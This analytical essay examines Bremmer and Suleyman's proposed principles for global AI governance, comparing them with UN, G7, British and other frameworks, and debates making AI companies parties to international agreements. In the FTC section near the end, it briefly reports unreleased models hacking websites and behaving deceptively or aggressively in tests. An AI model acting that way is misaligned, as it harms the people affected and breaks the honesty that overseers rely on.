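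The lack of a principle protecting rights also matters more because of what Bremmer and Suleyman propose. They want oversight of the whole supply chain, down to the users, and a board that can take models off the internet. In *The AI power paradox* they accept that "some level of online censorship will be necessary". A principle protecting rights would help limit such powers and give people a way to challenge mistakes. The only check the essay specifies is a veto for states, which would not help someone whose own government was misusing the powers.

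Still, a set of principles can include these values and do little to put them into practice. The British white paper has a principle of contestability and redress, but states that the initial approach creates no new rights or routes to redress. In 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights listed a lack of effective remedy among the problems with existing protections in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The White House commitments treat bias mainly as a subject for research, so a company could fund that research and still release a model that discriminates.

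### Bremmer and the UN principles

The UN body is an unusual test of the five principles because Bremmer helped to write its report. The Secretary-General appointed the body on 26 October 2023, about ten weeks after the essay appeared. According to the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* page, it has 39 members from 33 countries, serving in a personal capacity. The interim report lists Bremmer among them. Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues (2023) identify themselves as the body's executive committee in *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, an article presenting the report.

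The UN AI Advisory Body wanted AI governance to be inclusive; serve the public interest; develop in step with data governance; be universal, networked and rooted in adaptive collaboration among many parties; and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. The fourth of these principles combines much of what Bremmer and Suleyman call agile, inclusive and impermeable. Bremmer and Suleyman have no principle on data governance or international law, and the UN body has none on the burden of proof.

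"Inclusive" also means something different in each set. For Bremmer and Suleyman, it mainly means admitting the companies that already control the technology to AI governance. In the summary by the UN (2023), it means that all citizens, including those in the global South, can access AI tools and use them meaningfully. A forum of the largest companies and richest governments might largely satisfy the first meaning but fail the second.

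Bremmer and Suleyman describe technoprudentialism as guided by a precautionary credo, "first, do no harm". The UN body went further in its interim report. It called "do no harm" necessary but insufficient, and asked for accountability, binding norms and attention to "missed uses", the benefits people lose through excessive caution. For instance, schools that avoid AI because of privacy worries might leave children without teaching they could have had.

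The essay's central idea nevertheless reached the UN text. The advisory body suggested that a "techno-prudential model", like the macroprudential framework in central banking, might help protect global stability from AI. It added that the model must be "grounded in human rights principles", a condition missing from the essay. The body thought regular scientific assessments could begin within 6 to 12 months, but it expected the stability work to be slower. It allowed more than 36 months for an emergency response capacity with off-switches, or the end of 2026 at the earliest.

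None of this shows that Bremmer had changed his mind, because the interim report represents a majority consensus and members of the advisory body did not have to endorse every point. Its principles are also broad enough for people with different plans to accept. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* notes that the principles need to be spelled out further before they can guide the UN's work.

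### Did the essay overlook existing work?

Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, objected to the essay in a letter to *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that Bremmer and Suleyman had ignored the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G20, the UN's cultural agency UNESCO and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. This omission, he argued, made the problem look harder to solve than it is.

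He is right that the essay mentions none of the four. It does discuss the Hiroshima process, the EU's AI Act and the British approach, but describes even well-informed reformers as "shoehorning AI into existing or historical governance frameworks". Yet the OECD's 2019 principles had already shaped much of the field. G20 leaders drew on them that year, and both the British white paper and the G7 principles say they build on them.

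It is harder to show that this work made AI easier to govern. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, call the existing institutions a weak "regime complex", meaning a loose set of bodies that overlap but rarely coordinate. They find the G20 principles so vague that governments can endorse the same principle while holding opposing policies. All G20 members endorse fairness, for example, but the EU moved to ban facial recognition technologies, while China permits ethnic-recognition systems in the name of social stability. All 193 UNESCO members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the policy tools for implementing it.

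Rotenberg's strongest case is the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a convention that would require ratifying states to change their domestic law. None of the five official sets could do that. But Roberts and colleagues point out that states have been slow to ratify the council's earlier conventions, and that states outside the council have sometimes refused to ratify because they had no part in the drafting.

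Bremmer and Suleyman were therefore right that existing frameworks did not control frontier AI companies, but new ones would not necessarily do better. Roberts and colleagues attribute the weakness of current institutions to rivalry between states, dysfunctional international bodies and disagreement about which risks matter most. Any new board would face the same obstacles and would also have to win its members' consent from scratch. Roberts and colleagues conclude that strengthening and coordinating existing institutions is the most desirable and realistic course. This supports Rotenberg's view of where to begin, but not his optimism.

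The dispute is also narrower than the essay's language suggests. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos distinguish between applying existing institutions to AI, adapting them, creating new ones on an old model, and inventing entirely new models. Bremmer and Suleyman propose the third approach, with new institutions modeled on those in climate science, arms control and financial regulation, although they write of "starting from scratch". Rotenberg wants to make more use of existing institutions.

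### One World Trust's additions

One World Trust, a British charity that works on global governance, replied to the essay more favourably before the Bletchley summit. One World Trust's *Beyond the Paradox* accepts all five principles and proposes additions to three:

- Precautionary governance should also be anticipatory, so that regulators prepare for rapid advances, especially towards superintelligence.
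- Agile governance should also be reflexive, so that institutions review their own principles as well as their rules.
- Inclusive governance should also be fair, so that all countries have access to AI and the expertise to take part.

Anticipation adds little, because Bremmer and Suleyman already want to prevent harms before they appear. Reflexivity fills part of a gap but doesn't settle who may change a rule. Fairness adds the most, because a poor country can have a seat in a negotiation but no specialists to send, and One World Trust notes that international bodies have sometimes favoured larger economies.

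One World Trust also remarks that major sets of AI principles, such as those of the OECD and UNESCO, often omit precaution. The official sets of 2023 support this remark if precaution means a burden of proof, but less so if it means acting before harm occurs, since the White House, the G7 and the smaller group at Bletchley all called for testing before release. One World Trust supports the stricter version, a burden of proof, even though it may raise the cost of entering the market and so favour the largest companies.

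One World Trust finds that impermeability is uncommon in the literature but resembles the "comprehensiveness" sought by Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant in *Toward the Agile and Comprehensive International Governance of AI and Robotics* (2019). Their title also mentions agility, so it anticipates two of the five principles by four years. Bremmer and Suleyman's essay added the weakest-link argument as a reason for wanting complete coverage.

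One World Trust mainly criticizes the essay for proposing three regimes with no overarching convention to join them. The Trust cites the UN conventions on the law of the sea and on climate change, which set objectives and commitments and create institutions to carry them out. Such a convention could settle in advance whether the essay's stability board can overrule a state that refuses to take down a dangerous model. It would also require broad agreement among states, which the weaker texts of 2023 mostly did not need.

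### The sets by late 2026

The White House commitments have no end date. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and named no body to monitor compliance in the meantime. The text is now on an archived copy of the Biden administration's website.

The G7 supplemented its principles with the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which it describes as "voluntary guidance". It extended the eleven principles beyond developers in the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. Work continued under Italy's G7 presidency in 2024, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

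New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. The AI Safety Institute that Britain launched at the summit is now called the AI Security Institute. It was one of the bodies behind protective measures announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The UN advisory body had a twelve-month mandate and released its final report on 19 September 2024 (UN, 2024). That report kept the guiding principles of the interim version.

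Britain has moved furthest from its 2023 position. It still had no single AI statute in September 2026, but a government spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). That resembles the direct access that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted for regulators, though Britain would be claiming it alone. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants international agreement before it passes dedicated AI legislation, and plans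 to seek common standards through its G20 presidency in 2027.

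## Companies as parties to AI agreements: the argument and the record to 2026

Bremmer and Suleyman think governments cannot regulate AI by themselves, so their inclusive principle would make AI companies parties to AI agreements alongside governments. In the G20, by contrast, governments negotiate with one another.

### The argument

In *The AI power paradox*, the case for including companies runs as follows:

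1. Outside China, a handful of companies control what AI models can do, who can use them and where.
2. Those companies alone understand most of what they are building, while governments "neither understand nor control AI".
3. Any regulatory structure that excludes "the real agents of AI power" will therefore fail.
4. So companies should take part in summits and sign any agreements on AI.

The claim that excluding companies leads to failure could mean that rules fail if they don't apply to AI companies, or that rules fail if companies don't help write them. The first is clearly true, since such rules would do little to control what the companies build. But rules that companies had no part in writing can still work. Governments decide which medicines may go on sale and do not ask drug makers to sign the law, although drug makers know their own products best. Bremmer and Suleyman's argument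 depends on the second meaning, and the companies' power and knowledge do not show that it is true.

Bremmer and Suleyman give a separate reason for involving companies early. In previous waves of technology regulation, they write, governments gave companies so much leeway that the companies overstepped, and regulators then reacted harshly. This helped neither the companies nor the public. If developers joined the rule-making from the start, governments would have less need for "costly and adversarial regulation" later.

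The argument may also apply less to China. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that China may keep control of AI because it has integrated its technology companies into the state. In an agreement between the United States and China, American companies would then need to sign for themselves, while the Chinese government might be able to sign on behalf of Chinese companies.

Bremmer and Suleyman argue that companies should not have the same rights as states, which act on behalf of their citizens. They would leave some decisions to governments and let states keep a final veto. They also say that governments must guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, and that scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society organisations should take part too. They do not specify in the essay which decisions belong to governments alone or how to prevent capture.

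Bremmer and Suleyman cite the Partnership on AI as an example of a suitable forum. It is a nonprofit group of technology companies, research institutions, charities and civil society organisations, founded in 2016 by Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Suleyman, then at DeepMind, was one of its first co-chairs, which the essay does not mention. The group publishes guidance on responsible AI but cannot compel anyone to follow it. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in 2020 because it had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes. The partnership shows that companies will meet their critics, but it does not show whether they would accept binding rules.

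### Four kinds of inclusion

"Inclusion" can mean that governments consult companies, get information from them, let them vote on rules, or bind them to those rules. The argument supports some of these much better than others.

The companies' knowledge is a good reason to consult them, since a regulator who misunderstands how developers train models may write an ineffective rule. It is an even better reason to obtain information from them. If only the developer knows what a model can do, a regulator needs the power to demand test results, because otherwise the company decides which risks the regulator learns about.

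The companies' control over AI is a reason to bind them, but neither that control nor their knowledge is a reason to give them a vote. Bremmer and Suleyman do not explicitly ask for one. However, if an agreement binds only the companies that sign it, each company can veto its own obligations by refusing to sign. The states' final veto would not solve this problem, because it cannot make a company accept a rule.

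Bremmer and Suleyman want AI companies to have a larger role than banks have in the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the model for their own proposed stability board. Under its 2012 charter, the FSB should consult the private sector when it develops principles and standards. Only public authorities, international financial institutions and international standard-setting or supervisory bodies can be members, so JPMorgan Chase, which the FSB ranks as the most systemically important bank, has no seat in the plenary, the FSB's decision-making body. The chair may invite private representatives to specific plenary sessions after consulting the members.

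The plenary decides by consensus. If an AI board copied that procedure and admitted companies as full members, any one company could block a decision. Bremmer and Suleyman rule out giving companies equal standing with states, but they do not propose another way to make decisions.

The FSB does not need banks' signatures because national supervisors can bind the banks anyway. Bremmer and Suleyman could reply that an AI company's signature would substitute for the supervision that most countries still lacked in 2023. This is a reasonable argument for signatures as a temporary measure, but it weakens as governments gain the power to bind companies.

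### Who can sign a treaty

International law makes it difficult for a company to become a party to a treaty. The Vienna Convention of 1969, the main source of rules on treaties, covers written agreements between states. A second convention, from 1986, covers treaties that involve international organisations. Companies can sign contracts with governments, but these are not treaties.

The International Court of Justice applied this distinction in 1952, after Iran had nationalised its oil industry. Britain argued that a 1933 contract between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between the two governments. The court held that the agreement was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, and found that it had no jurisdiction over Britain's claim. An AI company could likewise make enforceable promises to a government without becoming a party to that government's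 treaties.

States have reasons to keep the distinction between themselves and companies. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) use the political scientist J. Samuel Barkin's term "sovereignty cartel" for the way states protect their exclusive status. Large technology companies are wealthier than most states, yet none can join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty. Weymouth, in *Digital Disintegration*, describes the international order as designed to discipline states rather than firms. This design helps explain why Bremmer and Suleyman want to change the order and why changing it would be hard.

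The UN is a particularly unpromising place to start including companies as parties to AI agreements. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) writes that international organisations like the UN are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies and often "vehemently opposed" to it. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution, its first on regulating AI. It called on states and, where applicable, "other stakeholders" not to use systems that pose undue risks to human rights, but it only encouraged the private sector to obey the applicable law.

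In their article for F&D, Bremmer and Suleyman concede that bringing companies into high diplomacy "may veer toward unprecedented". The International Labour Organization (ILO), which governments founded in 1919, is a partial precedent. Each member country sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The delegates vote independently, and a new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes. If every delegate votes, governments have half the votes, so they cannot pass a convention without support from employer or worker delegates. Employers have a quarter, which is too few to block one alone.

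ILO conventions bind only the states that ratify them, which then impose duties on employers through national law. Employers therefore vote on the rules without being parties to them. The argument from control supports the reverse arrangement, in which companies are bound but have no vote. The employers' delegate also represents employers in general and has a counterpart who represents workers. OpenAI or Google would sign only for itself and would have no such counterpart.

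Governments can avoid the treaty problem by asking companies for voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had accepted, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Inflection AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining the thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

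Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments included a Chinese company as well as its American rivals. But each company sets its own thresholds and faces no penalty for breaking its promise. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and some signatories missed the deadline. Chesterman writes that the Paris meeting at times resembled a trade fair more than an attempt by governments to restrain the private sector.

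| Role | Banks and the FSB | Employers and the ILO | AI companies and the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information | Banks report to national supervisors | Employers' groups can comment on governments' reports | Companies promise to publish frameworks |
| Vote on rules | No | Yes | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| Binding force | Through national law | Through national law, after ratification | None |

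None of these arrangements makes a company a party to a binding international agreement. A workable version of the inclusive principle might combine them, with governments negotiating the treaty, consulting companies on its technical content, requiring information from them, and binding them through national law. This would preserve most of what the argument for including companies supports, without asking states to give them a new legal status.

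### Capture, legitimacy and newcomers

Chesterman largely agrees with Bremmer and Suleyman about where power lies. He notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022. But he thinks companies have little interest in restraining themselves if it would reduce their profits. Users have an interest in seeing companies restrained, but almost no leverage over them. On this view, making companies parties to AI agreements gives more influence to those who already have the most.

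Chesterman also draws a different lesson from the financial crisis. Bremmer and Suleyman want a global body to communicate directly with systemically important companies. Chesterman recalls the argument that a bank too big to fail is too big, and extends it to technology companies that are "too big to regulate". Governments could break them up, or even nationalise them, as Britain took over the East India Company's territories and armies in 1858. He acknowledges that governments are currently unwilling to confront companies in this way. Only China has recently broken up large technology companies, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value.

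His remedy is therefore no easier to achieve than theirs. But it weakens the premise that governments cannot control AI, since some of what Bremmer and Suleyman describe as inability may be unwillingness. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* made this point against Bremmer's earlier writing on technology companies as quasi-sovereign powers, arguing that governments can limit or break up technology companies, which cannot do the same to governments.

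Capture is a danger even if governments exclude companies from negotiations, because companies can lobby ministers in private. A formal seat at least makes some of that influence visible. But a public record would expose only part of corporate power, which Srivastava and Bullock divide into three kinds. Instrumental power includes lobbying and campaign donations. Structural power comes from a company's position in the market and can determine which proposals governments consider. Discursive power shapes what people want and regard as normal.

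AI companies can steer the rules without lobbying if a regulator's staff learn which risks matter from the companies' own tests. Banning gifts from the companies and publishing every meeting with them would not prevent this. The best safeguard in the essay is in the targeted principle, which would give regulators direct access to models and the staff to examine them. Independent expertise would make consulting companies safer because officials could check what the companies told them.

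Bremmer and Suleyman admit that companies may lack the legitimacy that comes from democracy or from providing public goods. This matters little if companies only give evidence or obey rules, which requires no democratic mandate, but much more if they help decide what the public must accept. Some participating governments would also lack a democratic mandate, but that is a poor reason to add unelected companies.

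Agreements could also favour the companies that negotiate them. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 20%. Established companies could therefore support strict rules partly because those rules keep out competitors. Bremmer and Suleyman deny that recognising some companies as systemically important would stifle start-ups, but they do not explain how to prevent this. Obligations that depend on a model's capabilities would help, since they would spare small companies with less dangerous products.

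A short list of signatories has another weakness. Bremmer and Suleyman think that many smaller developers might overtake today's leaders. An agreement with only the current leaders would then leave out the companies that mattered most, and by the essay's own weakest-link reasoning, one missing company could be enough to cause a disaster.

Suleyman had a personal stake in the argument that AI companies should have a place in international rule-making, because he was running one, Inflection AI, at the time. The essay discloses this, and the binding regulation and proof of safety it calls for would have imposed costs on his company. His position is a reason to look hardest at the claims that benefit companies, especially the claim that they alone understand AI, but not a reason to reject the argument. Bremmer, who headed a consultancy that sells political analysis to businesses, had a less direct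 interest.

### What the authors have said since

Suleyman moved to Microsoft in early 2024 to run its consumer AI business. He had earlier argued that effective regulation includes a culture of self-regulation as well as law, according to GZERO Media's *AI governance*. In December 2025 he offered an example, telling Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system with "the potential to run away from us" (*Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence*, 2025). He called this a novel position in the industry. The pledge is stronger than a promise to test and publish, but Microsoft would decide when it applied.

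A profile of Suleyman by The National (2025) lists regulating AI's ability to improve itself and act with "complete autonomy" among the challenges ahead. *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing* (Gao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned companies against building anything beyond their control and said people should not assume regulation is harmful. These comments are milder than the essay's demand for legally binding national and international rules. Short remarks to journalists do not show that he has abandoned that demand, but none of these remarks repeats the proposal that companies sign international agreements.

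Bremmer has revised his view of the relationship between companies and states more openly. In 2021 he described a "technopolar" world in which technology companies hold power once reserved for states. He returned to the idea in "The Technopolar Paradox", a May 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he summarises the essay's argument that some technology leaders have stopped trying to escape the state and are trying to capture it.

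Bremmer's main example is Elon Musk. Musk's company SpaceX kept Ukraine online after Russia's invasion in 2022, but Musk later refused to extend its satellite coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack. He then spent nearly $300 million to help Donald Trump win the 2024 election and gained wide authority over the federal government while still running his companies. Bremmer fears that corporate and state power will fuse and public institutions will serve a small technology elite.

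If Bremmer is right, the 2023 essay's safeguards are too weak. A state veto protects the public from companies only if the state is independent of them. Where company leaders also direct government policy, they control the veto over their own proposals. Trade unions and civil society groups would then matter more, but the essay gives them seats without a veto.

The fusion may be less complete than Bremmer suggests. Wooldridge (2025), in *Tech bros are facing the end of the 'technipolar moment'*, argued that the American technology industry had little political influence despite its support for Trump. Chesterman notes that Musk had an office beside the White House only briefly. Srivastava and Bullock had already proposed a middle position, in which companies and states compete for authority while depending on each other. The European Union, for instance, regulates American technology companies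 but works with them to build its "sovereign cloud". Srivastava and Bullock expect states to insist on their supreme authority even as they rely on private AI to exercise it.

Bremmer also distinguishes between companies, describing Microsoft, where Suleyman now works, as a "national champion" that profits from close ties to the US government. Governments can favour one company while confronting another, so a single bargain between states and companies may suit neither group.

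### The FTC investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation in summer 2026. On 15 October a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed two of the leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The agency wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy. The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. On the day the FTC sent the demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its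 chatbot. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

This is the kind of adversarial regulation that Bremmer and Suleyman hoped early participation would make less necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigated even though both had joined the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024. But those commitments were not binding, and Congress had not passed a general AI safety law that the companies could have helped to write. The investigation is therefore evidence against using voluntary participation as a substitute for regulation, an approach the essay also rejected. It does not test whether early participation in binding rules would make adversarial regulation less necessary.

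The events fit Bremmer and Suleyman's account of earlier technology regulation fairly well. Governments gave AI companies considerable freedom, serious incidents followed, and officials responded with compulsion. It is less clear that including the companies in AI agreements would have prevented the incidents, because a developer can help write a good rule and still fail to contain a model.

Regulators can also cooperate with companies and still compel them. Bank supervisors, for example, talk to banks regularly and still penalise them. The FTC can demand internal records that a company might leave out of a voluntary report. It can also act against deceptive practices, so a public promise about safety may become evidence if the company breaks it. Voluntary commitments could thus gain some legal force in the United States without a treaty, but only where the FTC can show that a company misled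 consumers.

In October the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair helps to lead, announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and remedy them. The government could impose this duty without the companies signing an international agreement. But a national mandate does not reach every developer abroad, and an international agreement would have to fill that gap.

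Companies may still prefer clear rules to enforcement without them. In July 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described American AI policy as regulation "without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). His complaint somewhat supports Bremmer and Suleyman's claim that companies would gain from helping to write rules early. But a company that wants clear rules may also want lenient ones, so governments should be careful about the terms.
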